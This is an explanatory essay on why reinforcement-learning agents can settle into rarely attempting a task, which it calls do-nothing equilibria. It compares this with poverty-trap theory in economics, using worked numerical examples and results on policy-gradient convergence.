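# Do-Nothing Equilibria in Agent Training and the Economics of Poverty Traps

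## Idle options, clumsy attempts and poverty traps

A do-nothing equilibrium is a state in which a learning machine almost always takes a safe action that avoids its task, and training does little to change this. It can arise when the machine's first attempts are so poor that staying idle earns more reward. The machine then rarely attempts the task, so it gets little of the practice it needs to improve. Since the 1940s, development economists have argued over a similar pattern called a poverty trap, in which households or whole countries are too poor to invest in what would make them less poor. Both patterns have three rival explanations. The state may sustain itself, so that only a large enough push will end it. It may end slowly without help. Or it may be the best that the household or machine can do, in which case a push would be wasted.

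### Learning by trial and reward

The agents discussed here are programs that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. An agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, but nobody shows it the right action. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For example, the policy might be to answer a particular question with probability 0.7 and decline with probability 0.3. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Policy gradient methods do this by making an action more likely when it earns more than expected and less likely when it earns less.

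An agent that learns this way finds out about an action only by taking it. It therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that currently look worse. Exploring reduces its immediate reward, and any benefit comes later.

Many tasks leave room for an idle option, an action that avoids the task and earns a safe payoff, such as waiting, replying "I don't know", or working without a tool that the agent handles badly. The attempt rate is the share of occasions on which the agent tries the task or tool instead. In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught a model that reasons about pictures to use new tools, such as one for zooming in. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of its answers that used the tools then fell from about 55% to zero in 240 training steps, because the model was already better at reasoning in words alone.

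### When an attempt pays

Suppose that a success earns 1 point, a failure costs L points and idling earns 0. An agent that succeeds with probability q can expect an attempt to earn

$$q \cdot 1 - (1-q)L = q(1+L) - L,$$

which is more than zero exactly when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If the penalty for failure equals the reward for success (L = 1), trying is better on average than doing nothing when the success rate is above 0.5. The break-even rate rises to 0.75 when the penalty is three times the reward, and to 0.9 when it is nine times the reward.

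This is Chow's rule, which *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits to work Chow published in 1970. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general version from the theory of classification, which is to decline to answer whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from declining. Compared with a success, idling loses 1 point and failing loses 1 + L, so the general version says to decline when (1 − q)(1 + L) is at least 1, which is Chow's rule rearranged.

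Examiners can run the rule backwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests for language models should state a confidence level t in the instructions and charge t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that answering beats "I don't know" only above t. (For t = 0.75 the charge should be 3 points. The paper prints 2, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) puts right when it reuses the wording.)

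All of this applies to a test-taker whose ability is fixed, but a learner's ability depends on how often it has tried. With L = 1, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time loses an average of 0.2 points per attempt. Under Chow's rule, it should stay idle even if a little practice would raise its success rate above 50% permanently, because the rule considers only payoffs at the agent's current skill.

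### The curve behind a poverty trap

An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in unless something disturbs it. It is stable if small disturbances die out, as with a ball at the bottom of a valley, and unstable if they grow, as with a ball balanced on a hilltop.

Economists draw the poverty trap as a curve, with a household's wealth today on the horizontal axis and its wealth at some later date on the vertical axis. A 45-degree line marks where the two are equal, so a household gets richer where the curve is above the line and poorer where it is below. An S-shaped curve can cross the line three times. The lowest and highest crossings, where the curve passes from above the line to below it, are stable because a household slightly richer or poorer than either point moves back toward it. The middle crossing, where the curve passes from below the line to above it, is an unstable threshold.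 Households above it tend to get richer, and those below it tend to get poorer. CORE Econ's *A real-world poverty trap*, a textbook chapter, compares this threshold to a ball on a hill. A push is temporary help meant to carry a household past the threshold, and a big push is one large enough to do so.

*Poverty Traps*, by Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, starts from a loop in which earnings pay for productive capacity (livestock, schooling, health) and capacity in turn produces earnings. In Robert Solow's standard model of economic growth, a loop of this kind leads each household to a single level of earnings that depends on its own fixed characteristics, wherever it began, so the loop alone doesn't create a trap. A trap also needs a condition such as returns that increase with the size of the investment, or poor households that save almost nothing because they must eat first. Either condition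 can give the curve its bend. For purchases that can't be divided, such as a cow, Bandiera and colleagues draw the curve with a sudden jump at the threshold instead of a smooth bend.

Definitions of a poverty trap differ in breadth. Azariadis and Stachurski's earlier survey, also titled *Poverty Traps*, covers self-reinforcing mechanisms that cause poverty to persist. Bandiera and colleagues require at least two equilibria, the lowest of which is absolute poverty. By their definition, a household whose only equilibrium is low is poor but not trapped, though some economists call that a trap too. The stricter definition is better here because the number of equilibria affects what kind of help a household needs. One large transfer can permanently change the prospects of a household with two equilibria, but a household with only a low one needs regular support because the gains from a one-off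 transfer will not last.

The idea of a poverty trap is older than the term. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued in 1943 that industries in eastern and south-eastern Europe might be viable only if many of them grew together, in an article that contains neither "poverty trap" nor "big push". Nurkse (1952), in *Growth in Underdeveloped Countries*, described a circle in which a small market gives little reason to invest, and without investment, productivity stays low and the market stays small. He summarised it as "A country is poor because it is poor". Nelson (1956), in *A Theory of the Low-Level Equilibrium Trap in Underdeveloped Economies*, described the condition of many poor countries as a stable equilibrium with income per head at or near subsistence. Rosenstein-Rodan (1957), in *Notes on the Theory of the "Big Push"*, borrowed from an MIT report on foreign aid the image of an aeroplane that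 must reach a certain ground speed before it can take off; on this view, investing "bit by bit" is never enough.

### One agent, three verdicts

The same curve describes a learning agent once skill takes the place of wealth. Take an agent with L = 1, so that trying pays above a success rate q of 0.5. Above 0.5 it always tries. Below 0.5 it tries 5% of the time, which is its exploration. Write a for the attempt rate, and let each step of training change the success rate by

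$$0.2\,a\,(0.9 - q) \;-\; 0.1\,(1-a)\,(q - 0.1).$$

The first term represents practice. An agent that tries on every occasion closes a fifth of the gap between its present skill and a ceiling of 0.9, and one that tries less often closes proportionally less. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with idleness and pulls skill towards 0.1, the success rate of a complete beginner. In a real model, further training on other material can overwrite a skill the model no longer uses. The numbers are invented and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

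Two variants of this agent are useful for comparison. One has no forgetting term, and the other has forgetting but a ceiling of 0.45 instead of 0.9. If all three agents start at q = 0.4, their behaviour is initially indistinguishable because they have the same skill, attempt rate and average reward, but they then develop quite differently.

| Version | Left alone at 0.40 | Pushed to 0.45 | Pushed to 0.55 |
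|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting, ceiling 0.9 | sinks towards 0.18 | sinks towards 0.18 | rises towards 0.9 |
| No forgetting, ceiling 0.9 | passes 0.5 after 23 steps | passes 0.5 after 12 steps | rises towards 0.9 |
| Forgetting, ceiling 0.45 | sinks towards 0.13 | sinks towards 0.13 | below 0.5 again after 4 steps |

The original agent is in a self-reinforcing trap: its success rate returns to a low level after any push too small to cross the threshold. At 0.4, its rare attempts add 0.005 to the rate per step, while forgetting removes 0.0285. The rate falls to 0.25 after ten steps and settles near 0.18, where the gains and losses cancel. If it is raised to 0.45, it drops below 0.4 again within two steps. If it is raised to 0.55, attempts become worthwhile, so the agent tries every time, forgetting stops, and the rate rises to 0.62, then 0.68, and on towards 0.9. When the next step's success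 rate is plotted against the current one, the curve jumps at 0.5 from 0.47 to 0.58, from below the 45-degree line to above it. Economists draw the same picture for a household that must buy a whole cow or none.

How often the agent explores matters as much as how fast it forgets. If it tried more than a third of the time while below 0.5, practice would outweigh forgetting at every level up to the threshold. The low resting point would disappear, and the agent would rise past the threshold without a push.

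Without forgetting, the trap is transient, and the agent escapes without outside help. The agent at 0.4 tries only 5% of the time but keeps what it learns, and it passes 0.5 after 23 steps. An agent that always tried would get there in one step. The escape time, which is the expected wait before the agent leaves the low state, is roughly inversely proportional to the attempt rate. It is 112 steps at a 1% attempt rate and 1,116 at 0.1%. Someone who stopped that last run after a thousand steps and looked only at the attempt rate would see no change and might well conclude that the agent was permanently stuck, even though its success rate would have risen from 0.40 to 0.49. A push to 0.55 here would shorten the wait without changing where the agent ends up.

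The agent with the lower ceiling is a case of justified idleness. Its low state is the best available, because trying would lose points on average even after practice. Pushed to 0.55, it falls to 0.530, 0.514, 0.501 and 0.491, then mostly stops trying. Even with endless practice, it would settle at 0.45, where each attempt loses a tenth of a point on average. Something similar may happen with real tools. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) found that a visual agent's use of a zoom tool fell from about 20% of its runs to about 2% by the eightieth training step, while its accuracy rose. A decline in tool use is therefore not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

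### How the two fields match

An agent's skill corresponds to a household's wealth, and practice corresponds to saving, because both give up something now for a higher level later. The idle option is like casual day labour, which keeps a poor household fed but doesn't make it wealthier. Forgetting is like losing assets, either because they wear out or because the household sells an animal in a bad month.

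Aid corresponds to help in training, which comes in two main forms. A warm start is training on worked demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins, and it raises skill directly, much as the gift of a cow raises wealth. An attempt bonus is extra reward for trying, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It doesn't change skill at first, but a bonus of b points lowers the break-even rate from L/(1 + L) to (L − b)/(1 + L). In the worked example, a bonus of 0.3 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.35. The agent at 0.4 then tries every time, reaches 0.58 in two steps, and no longer needs the bonus. With the same bonus, the agent with the ceiling of 0.45 tries only while the bonus lasts.

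The three verdicts also have a counterpart in economic theory. In the model of household choice that Bandiera and colleagues treat as canonical, a better line of work requires a fixed upfront cost, and households differ in ability. The most able always find it worthwhile to save and invest, so their poverty is temporary. The least able never do, and they settle at a low level that no single gift would change. Only households in the middle can end up at either of two levels, depending on their starting wealth and luck as well as their ability. One village could contain all three kinds of household, so there is good reason to distrust any single answer to whether "the poor" are trapped.

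The analogy with poverty traps is weakest on saving. A household pays for investments out of its earnings and may be unable to afford them. An agent does not spend its reward, so it can always try. It stays idle because trying currently scores worse than doing nothing.

The analogy breaks down more seriously over foresight, since a household plans ahead and a policy-gradient learner does not. If the original agent, at its resting point of 0.18, tried at every step from then on, its first three attempts would lose an expected total of about 1.1 points. The fourth would bring a small expected gain, and by the eighth the agent would be ahead overall. Anyone who knew the equation and could bear the early losses would keep trying. Policy gradient doesn't account for this later gain, because it credits an attempt with the reward it brought in but not with the skill it builds for later in training.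 An agent can learn to sacrifice a piece to win the same game, but this method doesn't teach it to lose a game now in order to play better next month. An agent can therefore stay stuck in a place that a household with the same prospects would leave.

Bandiera and colleagues point out, though, that households of middling ability can remain trapped even when they follow the best possible lifetime plan, either because saving enough to escape is not worth the sacrifice or because they already consume only what they need to subsist. Economists can look for signs of foresight in households a little below a threshold, which should eat less for a while to get over it. An agent trained by policy gradient shows no such sign.

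A trainer can rerun the same agent from any starting point. Su and colleagues prepared three versions of one base model and put each through reinforcement learning. Tool use died out in one version and ended at around 80% in another, which had been given both a warm start and a bonus. Repeating this with more closely spaced starting points would directly reveal the threshold, if there is one. Economists can't do the same with people. According to CORE Econ, the proper test would move households up and down the wealth scale and check later which of them had returned to where they began. Economists have done the upward half by giving households livestock, but ethical and practical problems rule out the downward half. Even the upward half compares different households rather than rerunning the same one. Without such gifts there is even less data, because households near a threshold soon move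 away from it and surveys find few there.

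## The case that idleness reinforces itself

If a household could invest its savings a little at a time, it would have no threshold to cross, because each small investment would help pay for the next. Anyone who believes that poverty reinforces itself therefore has to explain what stops small savings from adding up. The usual explanation in economics is that better work requires a large investment all at once and poor people can't borrow the money for it.

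### A business that nobody will finance

Suppose that a household earns 100 a year from casual labour. With a business it would earn 400, but it needs wealth of 250 to run one. Each year it keeps half of its wealth and income combined and consumes the rest, so its wealth W changes from one year to the next according to

$$W_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0.5\,(W_t + 100) & \text{if } W_t < 250,\\ 0.5\,(W_t + 400) & \text{if } W_t \ge 250.\end{cases}$$

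A household that starts with 249 units of wealth has 174.5 a year later and about 137 the year after that, and it ends up near 100. A household that starts with 250 has 325 a year later and 362.5 the year after that, and it ends up near 400. The second household ends up about four times as wealthy as the first, although it started with only one more unit and the two are equally able and equally thrifty.

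Thriftier households would escape. One that keeps 80% instead of half goes from 100 to 160, 208, 246 and then 277, so it can open a business in the fourth year without help. If s is the share that a household keeps, the trap exists only when

$$\frac{100\,s}{1-s} < 250 \le 650\,s,$$

which means keeping between about 38% and 71%. Above that range, even a casual labourer eventually accumulates 250. Below it, a household that owns a business consumes so much that it loses the business again. Ghatak (2024), in *Inequality and Poverty Traps*, gives the same pair of conditions in general form: poor families must settle below the price of the investment, and families that can only just afford it must keep enough to afford it again.

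Credit removes the trap. A household with 100 could borrow 150 at 10% interest, open the business and have 385 left from its earnings after paying the interest. It would have 242.5 of its own after one year and 321 after two, when it would no longer need to borrow. The business is so profitable that even at 100% interest the household would have 175 after one year and 250 after two. It stays poor only because nobody will lend to it on any such terms.

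Lenders may have good reason to refuse. In a 2002 model by Ghatak and Jiang, borrowers can default and risk punishment, so lenders offer only loans small enough that borrowers would rather repay than default. If the expected punishment is equivalent to losing 60, the largest safe loan (ignoring interest) is 60, which lowers the wealth a household needs to start a business from 250 to 190. Households with less than 190 would need larger loans, so they can't get any. A household with 100, for example, would need to borrow 150.

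Two papers from 1993 made this combination standard. Galor and Zeira's *Income distribution and macroeconomics* applied it to schooling. In their model, as Galor (2011) describes it in *Inequality, Human Capital Formation and the Process of Development*, everyone has the same abilities and preferences, and families differ only in how much they leave to their children. A young person either starts work unskilled or pays a fixed cost for an education, and anyone who inherits less than that cost must borrow at a higher rate than savers receive. The children of rich families study, earn a skilled wage and leave enough for their own children to study. In poor families, each generation may stay unskilled and leave too little for the next to study.

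Banerjee and Newman studied how people choose between running a firm and working for one when wages depend on how many people do each. Ghatak and Jiang simplified the model by giving every firm one owner and one employee. If more than half of the population is too poor to start a firm, workers outnumber jobs and wages fall to what people could earn from subsistence work. Otherwise employers compete for workers, wages rise, and poor families catch up. Two countries with the same technology can therefore end up rich or poor depending on how many of their people started poor.

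General economic growth doesn't necessarily free anyone from the trap either. As Ghatak points out, the trap remains if growth raises both kinds of earnings and the cost of starting a business in the same proportion. If all three doubled in the example, every household would eventually be twice as rich, but the same households would still be stuck. The trap would disappear if casual earnings rose to 250 while a business still needed only 250.

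### Frictions and scarcity

Ghatak (2015), in *Theories of Poverty Traps and Anti-Poverty Policies*, distinguishes between poverty traps caused by outside frictions and those caused by how people behave under extreme scarcity. In a friction trap, poor people have the same potential as everyone else, but something in their surroundings, such as a missing credit market, prevents them from using it. One friction alone does not create a trap, because a household that faces a fixed cost borrows if it has good credit, and a household without credit starts small and grows if there is no fixed cost.

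A scarcity trap can arise even when markets work perfectly. A poor family that must buy food first may save a smaller share of what it has than a richer family does, and this alone can produce two stable levels of wealth. Suppose that everyone earns 200 a year and there is no business to buy. Households with wealth below 250, the same threshold as before, keep 40% of their wealth and income, and the rest keep 65%. Poorer households then settle at about 133 and richer ones at about 371. A loan wouldn't help, because there is nothing more productive to spend it on.

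The distinction affects what kind of help makes sense. In *Persistence of Poverty and Anti-Poverty Policies*, Ghatak (2017) argues that if missing credit is the main problem, making it easier to borrow and save may cost less than giving money away. If scarcity is the main problem, cash is usually best.

The forgetful agent's situation in the earlier worked example is closer to a scarcity trap, because the agent can always try. Its attempt rate jumps from 5% to 100% at the threshold, just as the saving rate here jumps from 40% to 65%. This jump creates the two resting points, so a trainer has no missing market to repair.

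### The hot stove effect

In these examples, the household and the agent are right about their present situation. The household can't afford a business, and the agent loses points by trying. But a learner can also get stuck because it wrongly believes that trying isn't worthwhile.

Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will afterwards avoid cold ones too. Because people avoid what went badly, they never discover if their first impression was too harsh, whereas repeating what went well soon corrects an impression that was too favourable.

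An activity whose payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 is worth doing, but the first result is negative 42% of the time. Learners who quit after a negative first result have seen an average payoff of about −0.73, and they collect no further evidence that might change their minds. If all learners quit as soon as their running average falls below zero, about three quarters of them eventually give up the activity.

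Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that sampling less after bad results, without quitting altogether, is enough to bias a learner's beliefs. In Denrell's example, payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two payoffs, then observes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and the final average is negative 58.7% of the time, because fewer later results offset a bad start than a good one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more bring the expected average down to 1/6, but if they average −1, one more brings it up only to −2/3. Online reviews show the same pattern, because a product with poor early reviews attracts few buyers who could correct them.

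Even Bayesian learners, who start from a reasonable prior estimate and give each new result the weight it deserves, are often too pessimistic. Denrell shows that their beliefs are correct on average across many activities, but if payoffs and prior estimates both follow bell curves, most learners still end up below that average. After a promising start, learners take a large second sample and discover that some of the activities are poor. They take only a small sample after a bad start, so their low estimates seldom change much. Many learners therefore end up with estimates that are too low, and a smaller number with high estimates balance them in the average.

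Even a learner that follows the best possible plan may stop exploring for good. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, considers a learner that repeatedly chooses between crossing grass that may hide a snake and taking a long detour. Only crossing reveals whether there was a snake. The learner weighs all future payoffs, including the value of what it might find out, and switches to the detour, if at all, immediately after a bite. It then takes the detour forever, because the detour brings no new information that could change its beliefs or its choice. A learner that stops in this way also overestimates the chance of a snake when that chance is small. Some of these learners are right to stop and some are wrong, but each judges that the expected harm from crossing again outweighs the value of finding out.

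When the problem is a mistaken belief, a push needs to supply evidence but doesn't have to improve anyone's skill. With a true mean of 0.2, the chance that a learner's average is still negative falls to 16% after 25 compulsory attempts and to about 2% after 100. An unskilled agent might need just as many attempts, but it would need them for practice, and its early results would confirm that trying isn't worthwhile.

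### Whether caution creates the trap

Cautious people might seem more likely to stay poor, since they avoid risks that could make them richer. Pham and Pham (2025), in *Wariness and Poverty Traps*, find that this depends on how productive the economy is. In their model, people work when young, live off their savings when old, and care especially about whichever period is worse. With c for consumption in youth and d for consumption in old age, each person maximises

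$$(1-\lambda)\,\bigl(u(c)+\beta u(d)\bigr) + \lambda \min\{u(c),u(d)\}.$$

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption, β is the weight on old age, and λ is wariness, which runs from 0 to 1. Each generation's savings become the next generation's capital. If capital starts below a threshold, it shrinks with each generation until the economy collapses.

Wariness can raise or lower saving. Suppose a person earns 100 in youth, cares equally about youth and old age (β = 1) and has logarithmic satisfaction, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. With no wariness, this person saves 50 whatever the return. If each unit saved returns half a unit, that leaves less to consume in old age than in youth, so a fully wary person saves 67 to consume 33 in each period. If each unit returns two, saving 50 leaves less to consume in youth, so a fully wary person saves only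 33. A little wariness therefore raises saving and lowers the threshold in an unproductive economy, and does the opposite in a productive one.

Pham and Pham also find traps without wariness, so wariness is not their general cause. But it can make several paths possible where there would otherwise be only one. In one of their examples, people care only about the worse period, and the economy starts with 1 unit of capital per worker. The next generation could have about 0.4, 0.9 or 1.6 units, because people's saving depends on the return they expect, which depends on how much everyone saves. At 0.4 the economy later collapses, and at 1.6 it settles at a healthy level. If people had the same logarithmic satisfaction but no wariness, only one path would be possible.

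The closest equivalent in agent training is a heavy penalty for failure, which has a less ambiguous effect on attempts. A wary household may save more to protect itself later, but a policy-gradient learner has no such foresight, so the penalty can only discourage it from trying. In the earlier worked example, an agent with a success rate of 0.6 rises towards 0.9 when the penalty for failure equals the reward for success. If the penalty is three times the reward, the break-even success rate moves from 0.5 to 0.75 and the same agent falls towards 0.18. If it is nine times the reward, the break-even rate equals the agent's ceiling of 0.9, so the expected reward for trying never exceeds that for idling, even at full skill.

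Heavy penalties also make results more variable, which should worsen the hot stove effect. An agent can average 0.2 points per attempt by succeeding 60% of the time with a penalty of 1, or 92% of the time with a penalty of 9. The standard deviation is nearly three times as large in the second case, and in Denrell's bell-curve model the bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation. Under the larger penalty, an agent needs nine successes to make up for one failure.

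### What the view predicts

If poverty reinforces itself, a household's eventual wealth depends on its starting wealth, even among otherwise identical households. This also means a gift must be large enough to have a lasting effect. In the example with the business, a gift of 100 raises a poor household's wealth to 200, but over the next three years it falls to 150, 125 and 112.5, leaving only an eighth of the gift. A gift of 150 raises the household's wealth to 250, and it eventually grows to 400. Three gifts of 50, a year apart, cost the same but don't lift the household out of poverty, because its wealth never rises above 187.5.

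Anyone with a limited budget may therefore have to leave some households out in order to help others permanently. With 300 to spend on three households that each have 100, an equal division changes nothing permanently, while giving 150 to each of two households frees both from the trap but gives the third no help. The threshold also determines whether a household recovers from a loss. A household at 400 that loses 140 still has its business and recovers, but one that loses 160 drops below the threshold and ends up at 100.

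Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, used large gifts of livestock in Bangladesh to test for such a threshold. They reasoned that people who are poor because of their own traits would return to where they started, while people who are poor for lack of opportunity would not.

However, a lasting benefit does not by itself establish this view. Ghatak notes that temporary help can also have lasting effects by changing what people are able to earn, as good training might. If training raised casual earnings from 100 to 200 in the example, the household would settle at 200 from any starting point below 250. The gain would be permanent even though the household had crossed no threshold. It would be stronger evidence if the effects of a push that was just too small faded, while those of a slightly larger push of the same kind lasted.

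### Whether exploration dissolves the trap

One objection is that nobody stays completely idle, since households have lucky years and learning agents explore. If there is always some chance of success, it seems that everyone must escape eventually. Ghatak agrees that no household is stuck forever if luck can move families both up and down, although a family may have to wait for a very rare event.

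The wait can be extremely long, and a small change in the size of the windfall can greatly lengthen it. Suppose that in one year out of ten, at random, the household in the example receives a windfall of 100. It needs two windfalls in a row to reach 250, and the average wait for that is 110 years. If the windfall is 90, two in a row are not enough to lift the household from 100 to 250, and the average wait rises to roughly a thousand years.

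Giannini (2026), in *Endogenous Poverty Traps in Continuous Time*, finds something similar in a model where the trap persists even with unlimited borrowing. Producers can occasionally buy a credential that raises their productivity, but the chance may lapse and the credential may become obsolete. Some who could afford it reasonably wait, because paying would leave them with too little capital to use it well. The result is what Giannini calls metastability, in which anyone can move between the low and high groups in the long run, but the economy remains divided over any period that matters for policy.

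For agents, the objection holds for mistaken beliefs as long as exploration continues. In Denrell's example, if learners took 100 further samples after a bad start and 1,000 after a good one, the bias would shrink from −0.141 to about −0.005. The objection can fail for skills that fade with disuse, because an agent can forget faster than it learns from occasional attempts. The forgetful agent described earlier stays at its low resting point however long training lasts, barring an exceptional run of luck.

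Agents also may not keep exploring. De Lara's learner stops because stopping is its best plan. A policy-gradient agent does not plan to stop, but it explores less and less if its attempts keep scoring worse than idling.

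## The case that idleness is slow to end but does end

If most poor countries were stuck below a threshold, their incomes would have stood still for decades, and any country that got past the threshold would have grown faster. In *Do Poverty Traps Exist?*, Kraay and McKenzie (2014) looked for these patterns, seldom found them, and concluded that traps are rare and mostly confined to remote or otherwise disadvantaged places.

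### Growth without a push

The poorest fifth of countries in 1960 grew by an average of 2.2% a year over the next 50 years, compared with 1.9% for all 110 countries with data and 2.1% for the richest fifth. At 2.2% a year, income almost triples in 50 years, so most poor countries should eventually outgrow a threshold unless it is very high. Some countries stagnated, but they were exceptions. Between 1960 and 2010, income per head went from $347 to $396 in Burundi, from $1,512 to $1,411 in Haiti and from $2,491 to $2,289 in Nicaragua.

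A single threshold can't easily explain even the stagnant countries. Nicaragua began the period seven times as rich as Burundi. If people in both countries were too close to subsistence to save, subsistence would have to cost seven times as much in Nicaragua.

A saving rate that rises with wealth doesn't necessarily create a trap either. In the earlier example of a scarcity trap, poor households settled at about 133 because their saving rate didn't rise until their wealth reached 250. If it rose at 120 instead, they would pass that point and settle at 371. Kraay and McKenzie cite estimates that national saving rates start to rise steeply at quite low incomes, which fits the version without a trap.

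The growth figures are weaker evidence than they look. As Ghatak pointed out, people can get richer and still be trapped if growth also raises the threshold for escape. The averages also hide slow growth in some poor countries, since the second-poorest fifth of countries grew by only 0.9% a year.

Surveys that follow the same households over time give more direct evidence. The ones Kraay and McKenzie review found no threshold in China, Hungary, Russia, Pakistan or Ethiopia, but found signs of one in South Africa and in some remote parts of Kenya and Madagascar. Most of these surveys covered six years or less and measured income with a lot of error, so Kraay and McKenzie put more weight on whether the supposed causes of traps exist.

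Among 2,200 small firms in Sri Lankan towns, 10% had started with $100 or less and 23% with $500 or less, with no obvious gap between small and large starts. This is evidence against one supposed cause of poverty traps, that a worthwhile business costs too much to start. A range of business sizes can remove a trap. The earlier household had wealth of 100 and could not afford a business needing 250. If it could also choose a business that needs 100 and earns 200 a year, or one that needs 190 and earns 300, it would start with the smallest and move up to the middle one in the fourth year. Its wealth would pass 250 in the sixth year, without a loan or a gift.

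Small firms can also be very profitable. In experiments that gave owners extra capital, the average return was about 5% a month in Sri Lanka and 20% a month in Ghana, although it was near zero for women in Sri Lanka and for women with very small firms in Ghana. However, randomised trials of microfinance found no strong effect on business growth or poverty, which suggests that a lack of credit is not all that keeps people poor.

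Kraay and McKenzie allow for exceptions. Some East African herders have no other work and can't borrow, and those with too few cattle can't make the seasonal journeys that would let their herds grow. Kraay and McKenzie regard the country where someone lives as the strongest case of a trap. Tongans who won a visa lottery and moved to New Zealand increased their incomes by 263% within months. Kraay and McKenzie also limit their claim to poverty that lasts for years, and take no position on poverty that lasts for generations.

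Even where there is no threshold, a household may stay poor because its income is rising slowly or because the income it can eventually reach is low. Economists often can't distinguish these cases using income data, but a learning theorist can distinguish them in a model by specifying the reward for each action in advance.

### How long a rare choice takes to recover

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that a standard form of policy gradient always reaches the best policy in the end. The agent keeps a score for each action, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The proof assumes that every action in every situation has its own score, that training covers all situations, that each update uses exact average rewards instead of sampled ones, and that the reward for each action stays the same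 during training.

The guarantee sets no useful limit on the wait. Suppose that an agent can either try or idle, and that trying pays D more on average. Let p be the probability of trying and z the score of trying relative to idling, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Policy gradient raises z in proportion to its effect on the expected reward, which is

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D\,p(1-p).$$

Each unit of z in turn changes p by p(1 − p), so

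$$\frac{dp}{dt} = D\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When trying is rare, p² is tiny. One factor of p is there because rare attempts contribute little to the average reward, and the other because a softmax probability near zero barely responds to a change in its score. This weakening of the training signal near zero or one is called saturation. Solving the equation gives the time needed to get from a starting probability p₀ to one half:

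$$T = \frac{1}{D}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and loses a point for each failure, D is 0.2. The agent needs about 540 time units to go from an attempt rate of 1% to 50%, and about 50,000 to get there from 0.01%, where a time unit is one update at a learning rate of 1. (If trying and idling have separate scores, as in the proof, both waits are half as long.) The attempt rate changes little for most of the wait. Going from 1% to 2% takes about 257 units, while going from 10% to 50% takes only 66.

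The same equation describes how the attempt rate falls. If trying loses 0.2 points on average, the rate drops from one half to 1% in the same 540 units. If trying later starts to gain 0.2 points on average, the rate would take another 540 units to climb back to one half.

### How failures hold back success

So far, trying has been a single action with a fixed value. But a beginner's attempts are a mix of right and wrong answers, and training can change the mix. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for the right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for idling, and each of these three choices has its own score. At first the agent idles 95% of the time, and only one in ten of its attempts is right.

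The average reward is then −0.04, so idling is better than average. Because idling is also very common, its score rises by 0.038 per time unit, while the right answer's score rises by only 0.005. The right answer therefore becomes rarer, even though it is the best choice. It keeps getting rarer relative to idling as long as wrong answers are more than twice as common as right ones.

However, wrong answers become even rarer. After about 190 time units, the attempt rate has fallen from 5% to about 0.7%, but half of the remaining attempts are right. The attempt rate then rises, and after another 190 units it is back at 5%, with nine in ten attempts right. About 15 units later, the agent is trying more than half the time.

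*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) calls this mechanism self-trapping. It requires at least one action worse than the favoured one, because the worse action's results pull down the average and make the favoured action look good by comparison.

The delay can depend heavily on where training starts. Mei and colleagues trained an agent to choose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The agent initially chose the worst action 94% of the time. When it started with a 5% chance of choosing the best action and a 1% chance of choosing the second-best, it was close to the best policy after 100 updates. When they swapped these two probabilities, the agent drifted towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. In another test, with five actions, the agent spent about 8 million updates near a poor choice.

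An extra reward for keeping choices random made the escape much faster, but it also stops an agent from ever fully committing to the best action. At the strength used in the five-action test, an agent choosing between trying and idling would end up trying 73% of the time if trying were worth 0.2 points more than idling, and 27% of the time if it were worth 0.2 points less.

Mei and Osband's remedy gives each result a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the action's advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average, multiplied by its surprisal, which is larger for rarer actions. At the start of the example, with the setting from their experiments, right answers would count almost fully, idling about half and wrong answers 5%. The right answer's score would then gain 0.007 per time unit on idling's score, instead of losing 0.033.

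For a version that ignores all worse-than-average actions, Mei and Osband proved a limit on how long the agent stays near a poor choice. In their proof, each action has its own score and the agent starts with a large enough chance of choosing the best action. If the agent favours action j, the best action has probability π₀(1) at the start, and all actions other than j together have probability ε₀, the limit is

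$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(j)}{\pi_0(1)},$$

where K is the number of actions and Δ is how much more the best action pays than j. By then, the best action has either caught up with j or the agent has left the region that the proof covers. Under ordinary policy gradient, the wait can be exponentially long.

The method fixes self-trapping but not saturation. The limit still contains 1/ε₀, so an agent that almost always idles may take a long time to stop. With only two actions, trying and idling, there are no worse actions to discount, so the method is no faster than ordinary policy gradient.

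The method also worked in a neural network, where actions share parameters and the proof doesn't apply. Mei and Osband trained networks to give one wrong answer to every image of a handwritten digit, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then retrained them with rewards for correct answers. After 10,000 steps of retraining, the error rate under the new method was about the same however long the bad training had lasted, while under ordinary policy gradient it was higher the longer the bad training had lasted.

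Shared parameters can make the method fail, though, by leading an agent to act when doing nothing is best. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, an action earns 10 points in one situation and loses 100 in another, while doing nothing earns 0. The two situations are equally common, and a single parameter sets the probability of acting in both, so the best policy is never to act. Ordinary policy gradient finds that policy. The version that ignores worse-than-average actions discounts the heavy losses and settles at acting one time in eleven, which loses about 4 points per decision on average.

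### Long chains and unlucky samples

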